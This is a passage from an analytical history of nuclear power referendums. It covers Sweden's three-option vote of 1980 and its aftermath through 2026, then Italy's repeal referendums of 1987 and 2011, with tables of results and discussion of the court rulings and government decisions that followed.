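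Sweden had held only three national referendums before 1980, on alcohol prohibition in 1922, driving on the right in 1955 and pensions in 1957. In each case opinion had cut across party lines. Voters rejected driving on the right by a wide margin, but parliament introduced it in 1967.

When Sweden decided to hold the nuclear referendum, it also postponed fuelling four new reactors until after the vote. The state later paid the power companies about 4 billion kronor for the delay.

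### What the inquiries found

Swedish governments often respond to political conflict by appointing an inquiry. Fälldin's first government set up an energy commission with members from the parties and other organisations. In 1978 it described four possible energy futures in detail but could not agree on one. After Three Mile Island, two new inquiries examined reactor safety and the consequences of a phase-out. Both reported in late 1979, in time for the campaign.

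The reactor safety inquiry treated a severe accident in Sweden as unlikely but possible. It called for better operator training, systematic study of incidents at plants, and repeated safety reviews of each reactor during its working life. It also wanted plants to prepare for a core melt in case precautions failed. One way was to fit a filter that would catch most of the radioactive material before it escaped. This would greatly reduce the harm from a core melt, though not its probability.

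The other inquiry compared a phase-out by 1990 with the use of twelve reactors. It considered a phase-out possible but expensive. Sweden would burn more coal and oil, electricity would cost more, and living standards would rise more slowly. The size of the loss depended on how much electricity the country would need, and forecasts at the time were too high. By 1983 the state utility, Vattenfall, had so much surplus power that it cut its prices considerably to find buyers. The inquiry had therefore probably overstated the cost of a phase-out, though nobody could have known that in 1980.

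### The ballot

In mid-December 1979 the five parties in parliament agreed on three options, which Swedes called "lines". A special act of January 1980 set the date and the wording. Statistiska centralbyrån's *Resultat från folkomröstningen om kärnkraft den 23 mars 1980* (1980) gives the official results and the text of the ballot papers, summarised here.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
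| Main supporters | Conservatives | Social Democrats, Liberals | Centre Party, Communists, People's Campaign |
| Number of reactors | At most the twelve in operation, completed or under construction | Same as Option 1 | Only the six in operation |
| Phase-out | At the pace that the need for electricity, for jobs and prosperity, allows | Same as Option 1 | Within ten years |
| Safety | Safety decides the order in which reactors close | Same as Option 1, plus a safety study of each reactor, safety improvements, and a safety committee with local members at each plant | Stricter requirements, and immediate closure if safety analyses call for it |
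| Ownership | Not mentioned | State and local authorities own nuclear plants and other important new power plants | Not mentioned |
| Energy policy | Less dependence on oil; reactors used until renewable energy is available | Same as Option 1, plus more energy saving, publicly led research on renewables, and limits on direct electric heating in new homes | More energy saving and much more renewable energy |
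| Other points | None | Protection for the most disadvantaged; a tax on excess hydropower profits | No uranium mining, reprocessing or reactor exports |

The ballot papers for Options 1 and 2 had the same text on the front, which the official report prints only once. Everything that distinguished Option 2 was on the back of its paper. Neither option gave a closing date. Later governments would have to judge how quickly reactors could close given the need for jobs and prosperity, so voters could not tell from the ballot paper whether the first reactor would close in ten years or in fifty.

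Option 3 set a deadline for closing its six reactors, which could run for up to 60 more reactor-years in total before then. Under the other two options, all twelve reactors would operate. If each ran for 25 years, as parliament later assumed, they would add about 270 reactor-years to the roughly 30 already completed. At Rasmussen's median estimate, the chance of at least one core melt in the remaining reactor-years was about 0.3 percent under Option 3 and 1.3 percent under the other two. At the upper end of the range he later allowed, the chances were about 3 and 13 percent.

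Voters could not choose to close every reactor at once, to continue nuclear power indefinitely, or to expand it beyond twelve reactors.

### Why there were three options

The People's Campaign had expected a choice between a phase-out and continued expansion. According to Kaijser, the supporters of nuclear power split into two options for tactical reasons, because the Social Democrats did not want to share an option with the Conservatives. The Social Democrats demanded public ownership, which the Conservatives would not support. They could also present Option 2 as a middle way, under the slogan "phasing out, but sensibly".

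Folkkampanjen offers a harsher explanation, that opinion clearly favoured a quick phase-out as the vote approached and the Social Democrats added a second slow one to split the vote. A side that divides its votes between two candidates normally harms itself. The supporters of twelve reactors could gain from the split only if Option 2 attracted people who would otherwise have chosen Option 3, and if parliament then counted Options 1 and 2 together, which it did. Option 2 plausibly kept some voters from Option 3, which had support among Social Democrats. Ulla Lindström, a former Social Democratic minister, was one of Option 3's best-known campaigners.

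Each campaign received 18 million kronor, and industry gave Options 1 and 2 much more. Supporters of Option 3 organised several hundred thousand people in local committees, and many studied *Vote No*, a book with a print run of 170,000. They warned of accidents, waste and the spread of nuclear weapons. Supporters of Option 1 stressed economic growth and Sweden's dependence on imported oil, and said little about the phase-out promised on their own ballot paper. Option 2's final rally focused on the damage that closing the reactors within ten years would do to jobs and social security.

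### One result, several majorities

Of the 6,321,165 people entitled to vote, 75.6 percent took part. Statistiska centralbyrån gives these figures for valid ballots:

| | Votes | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 904,968 | 18.9 |
| Option 2 | 1,869,344 | 39.1 |
| Option 3 | 1,846,911 | 38.7 |
| Blank | 157,103 | 3.3 |

Option 2 led Option 3 by 22,433 votes. If a plurality was enough, Option 2 won, and so did its proposal for public ownership, but no option received a majority. Options 1 and 2, which both provided for bringing twelve reactors into use, received 58.1 percent of the vote together. All three options provided for ending nuclear power, and their combined share was 96.7 percent.

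The 58 percent vote for Options 1 and 2 is better evidence of what voters wanted than the near-unanimous vote for a phase-out. Those 58 percent could have voted to keep the new reactors shut, but did not. The near-unanimity is mostly a product of the ballot, because anyone who wanted nuclear power to last had to choose an option that promised to end it, leave the paper blank or stay at home. The People's Campaign itself said that the Conservatives did not want a phase-out.

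Folkkampanjen argues that the votes for Options 2 and 3 together formed another majority, which obliged parliament to limit direct electric heating in new homes. But only Option 2 mentioned such heating. Option 3 called for energy saving in general, so it is a stretch to read a specific building rule into it.

How well Option 3 did in the counties depends on whether Options 1 and 2 are counted separately or together. It came first in 14 of the 24 counties, but it beat the other two combined only on the island of Gotland, by 208 votes. Its worst result was 24.9 percent in Malmöhus, the county in the far south with the Barsebäck plant. Lower Austria had also voted for the reactor on its territory. But the counties with the Forsmark and Ringhals plants gave Option 3 more than its national share, so living near a reactor does not explain the pattern.

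Option 3 might have won if the ballot had left out Option 2 and its voters had chosen between Option 3 and Option 1, the Conservatives' option. Option 3 would have needed about one in four of those voters, some 464,000 people. Nobody can know whether that many would have picked it, because the ballot recorded only first choices.

If Option 1 had been left out instead, most of its voters would surely have moved to Option 2, which had the same text on the front of the ballot, and Option 2 would have beaten Option 3 comfortably. Closure within ten years could therefore have won or lost depending on which rival the parties set against it, even if no voter changed their mind about reactors.

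### Twelve reactors and a closing date

The government and parliament acted on both readings of the result. A few weeks after the vote, the government let the four waiting reactors load their fuel, and two larger ones started up in 1985. In June 1980 parliament resolved that all nuclear plants should close by 2010. It based this deadline on the assumption that the last two reactors would start in 1985 and that each reactor would run for 25 years. The 2010 date was not on any ballot paper, although supporters of Option 2 had sometimes mentioned it.

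By 1985 Sweden's nuclear output had tripled, and the country generated more nuclear power per person than any other. About half of the new electricity went into heating houses, a use that Option 2, which won the most votes, had promised to restrain.

Folkkampanjen objects that the government also used the referendum to settle the question of waste. It says the government decided in advance that a combined victory for Options 1 and 2 would mean that the KBS method met the Stipulation Act's requirements. That would be a poor use of a referendum, because a majority cannot establish whether a store in the rock will leak, and the ballot papers for Options 1 and 2 did not mention waste. But the regulator had already approved the method, so Sweden had an official finding on waste, though a disputable one, which Austria had lacked in 1978.

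Sweden still had no site for the store. In April 1980 protesters at Kynnefjäll, north of Gothenburg, turned back a team that had come to drill test holes, and guarded the place for twenty years. The power companies' waste organisation, SKB, concluded that it could not build where local people strongly objected. In the 1990s it began looking for a willing municipality, and in 2009 it chose Östhammar, where the Forsmark plant stands. The government approved the store in 2022, more than four decades after the first reactors started up under the Stipulation Act.

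### The filter at Barsebäck

The recommendations on reactor safety had more immediate effects. Parliament required at least three full safety reviews during each reactor's life, and each plant got a local safety board, much as Option 2 had proposed. In 1981 the government ordered a filter for Barsebäck, whose two reactors stood only 20 kilometres from Copenhagen.

The filter, ready in 1985, was a concrete tower full of gravel, connected by a pipe to the reactors' containment buildings. In a core melt, steam and gas can build up enough pressure to burst the containment. The pipe would let them escape through the gravel, which would condense the steam and trap most of the radioactive particles. Noble gases such as xenon would still get out, but they do not settle on the ground and make it uninhabitable. Apart from these gases, the design was meant to release no more than about 0.1 percent of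 the core's radioactive material.

By the end of 1988 every Swedish reactor had a filtered vent. The reactors at Fukushima had vents in 2011, but no such filters. The Swedish government had therefore substantially reduced the risk that voters judged in 1980, by means that no ballot paper had mentioned.

### Two readings inside one party

In April 1986 the Forsmark plant detected fallout from Chernobyl before the Soviet government announced the accident. Birgitta Dahl, the energy minister, had represented Option 2 in many of the 1980 debates and now wanted to start the phase-out. An inquiry concluded that the accident did not change earlier assessments of the risks in Sweden and warned that immediate closure would severely harm the economy. In 1987 parliament made it illegal to prepare plans for a new reactor, a ban it kept until 2006. In 1988 it decided to close two reactors in 1995 and 1996,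 and Dahl called the start of the phase-out "irreversible".

Dahl's plan lasted three years. In *Sweden*, an article for the IAEA's bulletin, Wikdahl (1991) describes how paper, steel and timber companies told employees and local politicians what a phase-out would cost them. Swedish authorities had estimated that industrial electricity prices would double. In the autumn of 1989 the trade unions publicly attacked the government's energy policy, which Wikdahl considers probably the most important reason public opinion turned. Wikdahl was an energy consultant who plainly favoured nuclear power, but Kaijser also credits industry and the unions with defeating the plan.

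In 1990 Rune Molin, a union leader who had been the main spokesman for Option 2, took over the energy portfolio from Dahl. The following year he reached an agreement with the Centre Party and the Liberals that cancelled the closures planned for 1995 and 1996. It kept the 2010 goal but set no new date for closing the first reactor. Dahl had also campaigned for Option 2, but she held to its promise of a phase-out, while Molin held to its condition about jobs.

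In 1997 the Social Democrats made another agreement, with two smaller parties. It gave up the 2010 deadline but led to the closure of Barsebäck's two reactors, one in 1999 and the other in 2005. The government chose them because their location had strained relations with Denmark for decades, although the regulator had not found them unsafe. The state compensated the owner, partly with a share in the Ringhals plant.

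### The reversal

In 2010, the year the last reactor was supposed to close, ten were still running. After upgrades, they could produce more electricity than all twelve could in 1985. That June, parliament voted 174 to 172 to end the phase-out and allow new reactors, though only at existing plants and as replacements for old ones. The Centre Party, a member of the governing coalition, accepted the change. Parliament did not hold a second referendum and, unlike in Austria, there was no promise to hold one.

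More Swedish reactors closed for economic reasons than for political ones. Low electricity prices and the heavy safety spending required after Fukushima led owners to close two reactors at Oskarshamn and two at Ringhals, the last at the end of 2020. Six of the twelve remain, none of which had started by the day of the referendum, according to the start-up dates in Wikdahl. The other six, which Option 3 would have closed by 1990, have all closed, the last about thirty years after that deadline.

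Since January 2024, Swedish law has no longer limited the number of reactors or confined them to existing plants. In June 2026 parliament opened more places on the coast to new reactors, according to Regeringskansliet's press release *Fler möjliga platser för ny kärnkraft vid Sveriges kust* (2026). A week later the government decided to take 60 percent of Videberg Kraft, which plans three small Rolls-Royce reactors near Ringhals, according to World Nuclear News' *Swedish state taking majority stake in Videberg Kraft* (2026). Their total output would be over 1,400 megawatts. The European Commission must still approve the state aid, which the government thinks could happen in late 2027, according to Demokraatti's *Ruotsi päätti tukea uutta ydinenergiahanketta* (2026).

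Other companies have applied for state support. World Nuclear News' *Fourth application for Swedish state support for new nuclear* (2026) describes a plan for two large reactors at Barsebäck, where the old ones are being dismantled. A subsidiary of the Finnish utility Fortum wants to build next to the Oskarshamn plant, according to World Nuclear News' *Fortum's NuCore Energi applies for Swedish state support for new nuclear* (2026).

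In the election of 13 September 2026, the opposition Social Democrats, Left Party, Greens and Centre Party won 176 of the 349 seats, but after more than two months of talks they could not agree on a government. On 29 November the Centre Party changed sides. It joined the Moderates, Christian Democrats and Liberals in a minority government with 136 seats, and Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson presented his cabinet on 4 December, according to Xinhua's *Swedish PM unveils new gov't, outlines policy agenda* (2026). The four parties' agreement states that "the planned expansion of new nuclear power will continue", as quoted in Cunnane's *New Swedish government to maintain nuclear focus* (2026).

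*Sveket vid högersvängen* (Tovatt, 2026), an article on a website critical of the government's climate policy, called this sentence a historic betrayal two days before the Centre Party decided. The party led the opposition to nuclear power in the 1970s, but it had already accepted replacement reactors in 2010. The Christian Democrats also supported Option 3 in 1980. The new government therefore includes parties that backed each of the three options, and it plans reactors that all three ruled out. The youngest people who voted in 1980 are now 64.

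On 3 December, a Swedish government inquiry proposed that the state pay compensation when political decisions close reactors (Regeringskansliet, *Utredning föreslår statlig ersättning om kärnkraftsreaktorer avvecklas på grund av politiska beslut*, 2026). Such a right would reassure investors and make any future phase-out more expensive for taxpayers.

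## Italy 1987: three technical questions that ended a programme

On 8 and 9 November 1987, eighteen months after Chernobyl, Italian voters repealed three provisions of energy law. One let a committee of ministers choose sites for nuclear plants, another paid the places that hosted them, and the third allowed the state electricity company, ENEL, to join nuclear projects abroad. Voters were not asked whether any reactor in Italy should run or close. Yet Italy had closed all its nuclear power plants by the end of July 1990.

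The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Italy* lists four power reactors. Garigliano had closed in 1982, which left Latina, Trino and Caorso, with a combined capacity of 1,273 megawatts. ENEL was building two large reactors at Montalto di Castro, on the coast north-west of Rome, and had begun work on a second plant at Trino.

### Why voters could judge only clauses

An Italian referendum can only repeal existing law, and the most important rules on nuclear power could not be put to a vote. In June 1980 campaigners petitioned for a referendum to repeal nine articles of the 1975 act on siting nuclear plants, according to the Corte costituzionale, Italy's constitutional court. The court refused the petition in 1981. The constitution does not allow referendums on treaty commitments, and Italy had joined Euratom, the European treaty that promotes peaceful nuclear energy. The court considered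 the siting act too closely tied to that treaty, according to *Il referendum sull'energia nucleare*, a Senate research briefing (Buonomo and Bonanni, 2011).

Voters could not repeal the national energy plan either, although it set the number of plants. *Il rischio dell'atomo*, a guide to the referendum written for the magazine Il Margine shortly before the vote, concluded that the campaigners had to attack minor clauses because they could not attack the main decisions. A proposal submitted to the Chamber of Deputies in June 1986 would have asked voters directly about nuclear electricity in an advisory referendum, but it failed.

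Edoardo Ronchi and other campaigners registered their three petitions in May 1986, within two weeks of the Chernobyl accident. By August they had more than 950,000 signatures for each, nearly twice the number required. In *Sentenza 25/1987* (1987), the Corte costituzionale admitted all three questions because they did not affect Italy's commitment to nuclear energy. It held that payments and siting powers were domestic matters, and that ENEL's foreign partnerships were business arrangements outside the treaty.

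### Sites, payments and projects abroad

Under the 1975 act, an interministerial committee for economic planning (CIPE) chose the regions that would host nuclear plants. Each region then had to propose at least two sites, or parliament could choose a site by law. Local authorities resisted for years, so an act of January 1983 let CIPE choose the area when a region missed its deadline. The first question was whether to repeal this power. Il Margine told its readers that a yes vote would return the decision to parliament, where the public could follow it, but that CIPE would still choose the regions.

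The same act required ENEL to pay local municipalities half a lira for each kilowatt-hour generated by plants in their area that burned neither oil nor gas. ENEL also owed them 12,000 lire per kilowatt of capacity for new nuclear plants and 8,000 for new coal plants. At the nuclear rate, Montalto's two 982-megawatt reactors would have brought the area about 23.6 billion lire. The second question was whether to repeal these payments. Its text listed the clauses one by one, including the rule for adjusting the sums for inflation (Comune di Rimini, 1987).

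Opponents said the payments put a price on people's health. Il Margine pointed out that supporters of nuclear power might also object to them, since people living below dams received nothing for their risk. The payments also covered coal plants, so a yes vote was a vote against the coal payments too.

The third question was whether to remove a phrase in a 1973 act that let ENEL build and run nuclear plants with foreign partners. ENEL owned a third of the company behind Superphénix, a 1,200-megawatt French fast breeder reactor. A breeder produces more plutonium than it consumes, and plutonium can be used in weapons. Il Margine called this question the closest to the real dispute, because anyone who wanted Italy to keep nuclear power would presumably want it to work with other countries.

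The first two questions were more damaging to the programme than they looked, because they removed both of the means the government had created in 1983 to overcome local resistance. This would make new plants harder to build, but it gave no legal grounds for closing existing ones.

### What the experts had advised

In June 1986 both houses of parliament halted the energy plan that the government had approved in March, and asked for a national conference on energy and safety. The conference took place in Rome from 24 to 27 February 1987. *L'ultimo respiro del nucleare italiano* (Labbate, 2025), a history based on the papers of the ministers involved, reports that environmental groups pulled out a few days before and that politicians almost ignored it. The experts who attended urged Italy to keep nuclear power.

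Much of the argument was about how much energy the country would need. Italy had used the equivalent of 146 million tonnes of oil in 1985. The conference's technical commission prepared scenarios of 180, 160 and 142 million tonnes for 2000, and treated only the highest as realistic. Two dissenting members, Gianni Mattioli and Massimo Scalia, replied that consumption would not exceed 160 million even without new measures to save energy. They had reason to distrust high forecasts, because a draft plan of 1980 had predicted 220 million tonnes for 1990.

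One working group voted for a text supporting a substantial nuclear programme over one supporting a reduced programme. Paolo Baffi, a former governor of the central bank, told the conference that Italy "must remain in the nuclear culture", because it would otherwise lose the skills needed for later, safer reactors. He also wanted rigorous risk analysis, emergency plans and arrangements for waste. The case was mainly about energy and industry, and a voter could accept all of it and still think the residual risk too high.

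The safety regulator was ENEA-DISP, a directorate of the national energy agency ENEA. ENEA also developed reactors, including PEC, an experimental reactor in the Apennines, so critics doubted the directorate's independence. Parliament had already voted to separate the directorate from ENEA, and industry minister Adolfo Battaglia agreed that this should happen soon, but it had not happened by the referendum.

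Camera dei deputati's *Resoconto stenografico* (1987) records a debate held five weeks after the vote, in which opponents of the Montalto plant complained that the regulator, DISP, had already cleared its design and the work done so far. They wanted the national health institute and universities to join any new review. Battaglia answered that the law gave the task to DISP, and that parliament could not accept only the verdicts of people it agreed with.

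At parliament's request, DISP and the IAEA had also examined Caorso and Trino. Neither Battaglia's statement nor the motions before the Chamber cited a safety finding that required any plant to close. Battaglia promised to check that Caorso and Trino met parliament's safety conditions. When the deputy Gianni Tamino asked him what he had done with DISP's results so far, the minister told Tamino not to change the subject.

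### The vote

Buonomo and Bonanni give the interior ministry's count. Turnout was 65.1 percent, well above the quorum.

| Question | Yes | No | Yes share of valid votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal CIPE's power to choose sites | 20,984,110 | 5,059,819 | 80.57% |
| Repeal payments to host regions and municipalities | 20,618,624 | 5,247,887 | 79.71% |
| Repeal ENEL's right to join nuclear projects abroad | 18,795,852 | 7,361,666 | 71.86% |

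Voters also decided two questions about the justice system on the same days, so nuclear power alone does not explain the turnout. About one voter in twelve left each nuclear ballot paper blank.

Most parties supported at least part of the repeal. The Socialist leader, Bettino Craxi, had raised doubts about reactor safety in 1976. Hardenberg's article on the Environment & Society Portal therefore oversimplifies the Socialists' position when it describes them and the Communists as traditional supporters of nuclear power who changed sides after Chernobyl. The Christian Democrats, the largest party, recommended voting yes on two of the questions and no on the one about projects abroad.

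Many voters did not follow their parties on the third question. La Repubblica (1987) calculated that the parties that wanted a no had about 43 percent of the vote between them, but the no side won only 28 percent. Some voters distinguished between the questions, since the third received 2.2 million fewer yes votes than the first.

Supporters of a yes vote disagreed about what it meant. A page in l'Unità (1987), the Communist newspaper, presented three yes votes as the start of a new energy policy based on conservation and renewable sources. The Socialists stated in a policy document that the referendums were about the safety of nuclear power, not whether to accept it. They wanted a pause of a few years. Socialists who hoped for safer reactors and Greens who wanted every reactor shut therefore cast the same vote.

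### How the plants closed

On 10 November, the day after polling ended, Mattioli and Scalia, by then Green members of parliament, moved to close all operating plants and stop work on the others. Battaglia told the Chamber on 16 December that, in view of the results, the government of the Christian Democrat Giovanni Goria would suspend the programme of further plants, stop work on the second plant at Trino and close Latina. He gave no safety reason for closing Latina. But the government would keep a "limited nuclear presence" and complete Montalto if conversion to another fuel proved impractical and the plant could be made safe.

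Two days later Goria called a confidence vote on the matter and won. The Chamber's resolution also called for a five-year halt to new nuclear plants. So six weeks after the referendum, parliament had backed a government that intended to keep some nuclear power.

This compromise broke down over the Montalto plant. Goria let a January deadline pass without deciding the plant's future because his coalition partners, the Socialists, opposed it. On 10 March 1988 his government ordered work to resume, and the Socialists objected so strongly that he resigned the next day. His successor, Ciriaco De Mita, announced in April that Montalto would become a conventional power station. Labbate attributes the change to political pressure on the new government.

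Battaglia's own committee of energy experts finished its work that June and still called nuclear power, with safer technology, "indispensable" for Italy to meet European energy targets. In September, De Mita nonetheless sent parliament a plan to give up nuclear power as a source of electricity.

Caorso and Trino were the last nuclear plants to close. On 12 June 1990, under Giulio Andreotti's government, the Chamber voted to close both permanently. The Senate had asked only for an updated energy plan. CIPE, the committee whose power over sites the referendum had removed, completed the closures with a resolution of 26 July.

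| Plant | What happened | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Latina | Closed, December 1987 | Goria government |
| Second plant at Trino | Work stopped, December 1987 | Goria government |
| Montalto di Castro | Became a conventional power station | De Mita government |
| PEC experimental reactor | Never completed | Senate vote in 1987; De Mita's energy plan of 1988 |
| Caorso and the first Trino plant | Closed permanently, July 1990 | Chamber of Deputies; CIPE under Andreotti |

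*The Rise and Fall of Nuclear Italy* (Gerlini, 2020), the Italian chapter of Kirchhof's volume, dates the closure of Latina to November 1986, a year before the referendum, but the reactor may have stopped then and closed formally later. Trino stopped running in 1987, so the 1990 vote made an existing shutdown permanent. According to l'Unità (1987), the Senate made its decision on PEC by attaching a condition to 350 billion lire for ENEA that barred the agency from continuing the reactor.

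Within days of the referendum, ENEL asked who would repay the 6,550 billion lire it stood to lose if Italy gave up nuclear power. A committee of the Senato della Repubblica (1989) heard that the decisions had eliminated 3,120 megawatts of planned capacity. Electricity imports had risen by about 35 percent in 1988, and the power lines from abroad were close to their safe limits.

### Who closed the reactors

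Italian voters did not legally close the reactors, although people often say they did. The 1962 act governing the peaceful use of nuclear energy remained in force, and Buonomo and Bonanni find no legal obstacle to continuing the programme after 1987, apart from the limits the three repeals imposed. They call the exit a political choice. Andreotti, whose government carried out the last closures, said later in 1990 that the referendum had not required them.

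Three governments also drew different conclusions from the same result. Goria wanted to continue within the new limits, De Mita gave up Montalto, and Andreotti accepted the end of nuclear generation. The governments would have had much less room to disagree if the ballot had contained an instruction to close the plants.

The vote still mattered a great deal. Goria's government cited it as the reason for suspending new plants, and even Battaglia, who wanted to keep nuclear power, called the results irrefutable. The vote strengthened the Socialists against their partners in the dispute that brought Goria down. It also changed the programme's economics, because ENEL could no longer offer host communities the payments set in 1983. Without the referendum, Montalto would probably have had a better chance of opening as a nuclear plant.

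The 80 percent of voters opposed letting ministers override a region. They could oppose that for any project, such as a motorway, so the figure does not measure support for closing Caorso. Labbate thinks the politicians who ended the programme gave more weight to popularity than to the country's energy needs, and that they could at least have continued research and work with other countries. Nobody asked voters whether they would have accepted that, or an old reactor with stricter safety conditions.

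Austria's parliament had also gone further than its referendum, but it did so by passing a ban within six weeks. Italy took almost three years to close its plants and never banned nuclear power, so a later government that wanted new reactors had no ban to repeal.

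## Italy 2011 and the law of 2026: how long a popular no lasts

Silvio Berlusconi's government, elected in 2008, was the first to try to return Italy to nuclear power. It failed on 12 and 13 June 2011, three months after Fukushima, when 94 percent of valid votes went against the plan. The text on the ballot was only days old, because the government had rewritten the law to prevent the referendum. In September 2026 parliament opened the way to nuclear plants again, and Italians are now arguing about how long the 2011 result binds their politicians.

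### A petition against every rule that allowed a plant

Berlusconi wanted nuclear plants to supply a quarter of Italy's electricity. In 2009 ENEL and the French utility EDF agreed to study at least four EPRs, large reactors of the type EDF was building at Flamanville in Normandy. A 2008 decree had already made nuclear plants part of the national energy strategy. An act of July 2009 delegated the details to the government, which set them out in February 2010 in a legislative decree, a law that the government writes within limits set by parliament. This decree covered sites, permits, payments to host communities and a publicity campaign.

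Antonio Di Pietro, a former anti-corruption prosecutor who led the small party Italy of Values, and three others petitioned to repeal the provisions that allowed new plants. The list of passages to be repealed, which includes whole chapters, single words and one comma, fills about seven pages of the English translation of the Constitutional Court's judgment.

The court admitted the question on 12 January 2011, two months before Fukushima. In *Judgment No. 28 of 2011* (Tesauro, 2011), it held that a treaty blocks a referendum only if repeal would break a specific obligation, and it found no such obligation. The Euratom treaty had kept the central rules on nuclear power off the ballot in the 1980s, but the court now read it more narrowly. One of the treaty's aims is to establish the basic installations for nuclear energy, but no clause obliges a member state to build plants or stops it from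 banning them. The Lisbon Treaty, in force since December 2009, also lets each country choose its energy sources.

The court must also check that a question is clear and deals with one subject. All these scattered passages served to permit new nuclear plants, so voters could reasonably answer with a single yes or no. Cutting out individual words was acceptable because the promoters wanted to keep the rules on waste storage and on the old, closed plants.

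The 2011 question was therefore much closer to the real dispute than the three questions of 1987, but it could not create a ban. It also could not restore older siting rules, because Tesauro held that repealing a repeal does not revive the earlier law. A yes would remove the procedure for building a plant, but a later parliament could write another.

### The question moves to a new text

In late March 2011 the government halted plant construction for at least a year, according to World Nuclear News' *Italy's Senate approves a return to nuclear power* (2026). On 19 April it proposed that parliament repeal the rules targeted by the referendum. A referendum normally lapses if the law it targets is repealed before the vote. A week later, Berlusconi said beside the French president that a vote so soon after Fukushima would have ruled out nuclear power for many years, and that he wanted public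 opinion to calm down first. The change became law on 26 May, 17 days before the vote.

Under one paragraph of the new text, Italy would not proceed with its nuclear programme, so that it could gather more scientific evidence on safety. Another required the government to adopt a national energy strategy within twelve months, taking account of international assessments of the available technologies, and neither paragraph excluded nuclear power from that strategy.

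Under a 1978 Constitutional Court ruling, parliament cannot escape a referendum by rewording a law. If the new version keeps the guiding principles and essential content of the old one, the vote goes ahead on the new version. On 1 June the office that supervises referendums at the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest ordinary court, moved the question to the two paragraphs. On 7 June, five days before polling, the Constitutional Court admitted the new question.

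The resulting ballot let voters repeal two paragraphs, one of which, read literally, halted the nuclear programme. A careful reader who wanted no reactors might therefore have preferred to keep that paragraph. The courts and both campaigns, however, treated the two paragraphs as a way of keeping the nuclear option open. Italians living abroad had already received postal ballots with the old question.

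In *Abrogazione popolare e vincolo per il legislatore*, the constitutional lawyer Ferri also points out a gap in the 1978 rule. Parliament can avoid a referendum by changing a law substantially, then change it back later because no popular vote binds it. Berlusconi's explanation in April had made this easy to suspect in the nuclear case, and Ferri notes that the possibility arose there.

### A safety agency with nothing to review

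The 2009 act created a Nuclear Safety Agency to assess plants, inspect them and order operators to comply with the rules. Its president, appointed in November 2010, was Umberto Veronesi, a cancer surgeon and former health minister who supported nuclear power. The board also included nuclear engineers. In early 2011 the agency still had no offices of its own, and Mario Monti's government abolished it that December.

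The agency never reviewed a reactor. The government had not adopted the nuclear strategy that had to come first, nobody had certified a site, and no company had applied to build. If one had applied, the agency might have been able to rely on a foreign review. One clause on the petition's list made design approvals from other countries in the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency valid in Italy if they were less than ten years old and the Italian agency consented. Regulators in France and Finland had already approved the construction of EPRs.

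Italian voters in 2011 had no safety finding on any reactor that might be built in their country. The closest thing to an official statement was the new text, in which the government conceded that Italy needed more evidence on nuclear safety before going ahead. Voters had more to go on in Austria in 1978, where there were 49 construction permits to consider, and in Sweden in 1980, where there were two new official inquiries.

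### Why the yes share was so high

Giornale di Brescia's *Perché il nucleare può tornare dopo due referendum che hanno detto «no»* reports 25.6 million yes votes, or 94.05 percent of valid votes, on a turnout of 54.79 percent. Very few Italian votes are so lopsided, and the quorum partly explains the margin.

Let *y* be the share of the whole electorate that votes yes to repeal and *n* the share that votes no. Ignoring blank ballots, repeal succeeds only if *y* + *n* is more than one half and *y* is larger than *n*. Suppose 40 percent of the electorate votes yes and another 30 percent wants to keep the law. If the second group votes no, turnout is 70 percent and voters repeal the law by 57 percent to 43. If it stays home, turnout is 40 percent and the law survives.

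Voting no helps only when the no side can win outright. When between a quarter and a half of the electorate votes yes, voting no can cause the repeal it is meant to prevent. If 45 percent of the electorate votes yes, the law survives if everyone else stays at home, but falls if 6 percent turn out to vote no, with 88 percent of the votes cast for repeal.

Opponents of repeal had learned long before 2011 that they could defeat a referendum by abstaining and keeping turnout below the quorum. No Italian repeal referendum had reached the quorum since 1995, and Berlusconi indicated that he would probably not vote. Only about 1.6 million people voted no on the nuclear question, while the three questions of 1987 each drew between 5.1 and 7.4 million no votes. Support for nuclear power had surely fallen after Fukushima, but probably not by enough to explain the difference.

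The electorate was about 50.4 million, so yes voters made up about 51 percent of it and no voters about 3 percent. The strength of opposition to nuclear power across the whole electorate also depends on what nonvoters thought.

| Assumption about those who did not vote | Yes share |
|---|---|
| They were divided like those who voted | 94% |
| Those who would vote in a general election opposed repeal; the rest had no view | About 65% |
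| All of them opposed repeal | 51% |

The second row assumes that about four in five would vote in a general election, as in 2008. This is only a rough guide because some people skip referendums for lack of time or interest. Even the last row, which is unrealistically favorable to nuclear power, leaves a narrow majority for repeal. Yes votes alone exceeded half the electorate by around 400,000, so the referendum would have met the quorum even if every no voter had stayed at home. The 94 percent yes vote overstates the opposition, but the result did not depend on a miscalculation by nuclear power's supporters.

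### Four questions on the same days

The nuclear result may well have depended on the other questions. Besides the nuclear ballot paper, voters received two on local public services and the price of water, and a fourth on a law that let the prime minister and other ministers put off their criminal trials by citing official duties. Berlusconi, the prime minister, was a defendant in several trials at the time.

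Turnout on the four questions differed by less than a twentieth of a percentage point, so nearly everyone who came took all four ballot papers. The water campaign had collected about 1.4 million signatures, far more than it needed, and the trials gave Berlusconi's opponents a strong reason to vote. Turnout exceeded the quorum by about 2.4 million people, fewer than one voter in eleven. If that many came only for the water or the trials, the nuclear question would have missed the quorum on its own.

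The nuclear question may also have drawn voters to the other questions. Fukushima was still in the news, and the government's critics suspected that it had tried to remove the nuclear question partly to keep turnout low on the one about trials. The figures don't show which question brought people to the polls, but the nuclear result became binding on days when voters had several reasons to turn out against the government.

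Ferri also notes that the campaign presented both water questions as votes for public water, under a "2 yeses" logo, although one of them covered nearly all local public services, from buses to refuse collection. Many voters may not have known what they were repealing. The nuclear question was obscurely worded, but few people can have misunderstood the issue. Berlusconi said on the second day of voting that Italy would have to say goodbye to nuclear plants.

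### What parliament may do after a repeal

The water vote led to the ruling that now governs the nuclear dispute. Voters had repealed rules that sharply limited local authorities' right to run services through their own companies. The government issued new rules 23 days after the repeal was officially published. These were even stricter and copied much of the old text. They exempted water, presumably to satisfy the campaigners. Six regions challenged the new rules in court.

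In judgment 199 of July 2012 the Corte costituzionale struck down the new rules, the first time it had annulled a law for restoring what voters had repealed. The rules exempted water, but the court still annulled them because the repealed text had covered almost all local services. To decide whether parliament had restored the old law, the court applied the test from its 1978 ruling, which is whether the new text changes the guiding principles or the essential content. This test had kept the nuclear question on the ballot, and the judgment showed that it also protects a referendum's result after the vote.

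The court limited this protection. Parliament may still legislate on the subject but may not bring the repealed rules back. That prohibition ends once the "political framework" or the "factual circumstances" have changed enough to justify a reversal.

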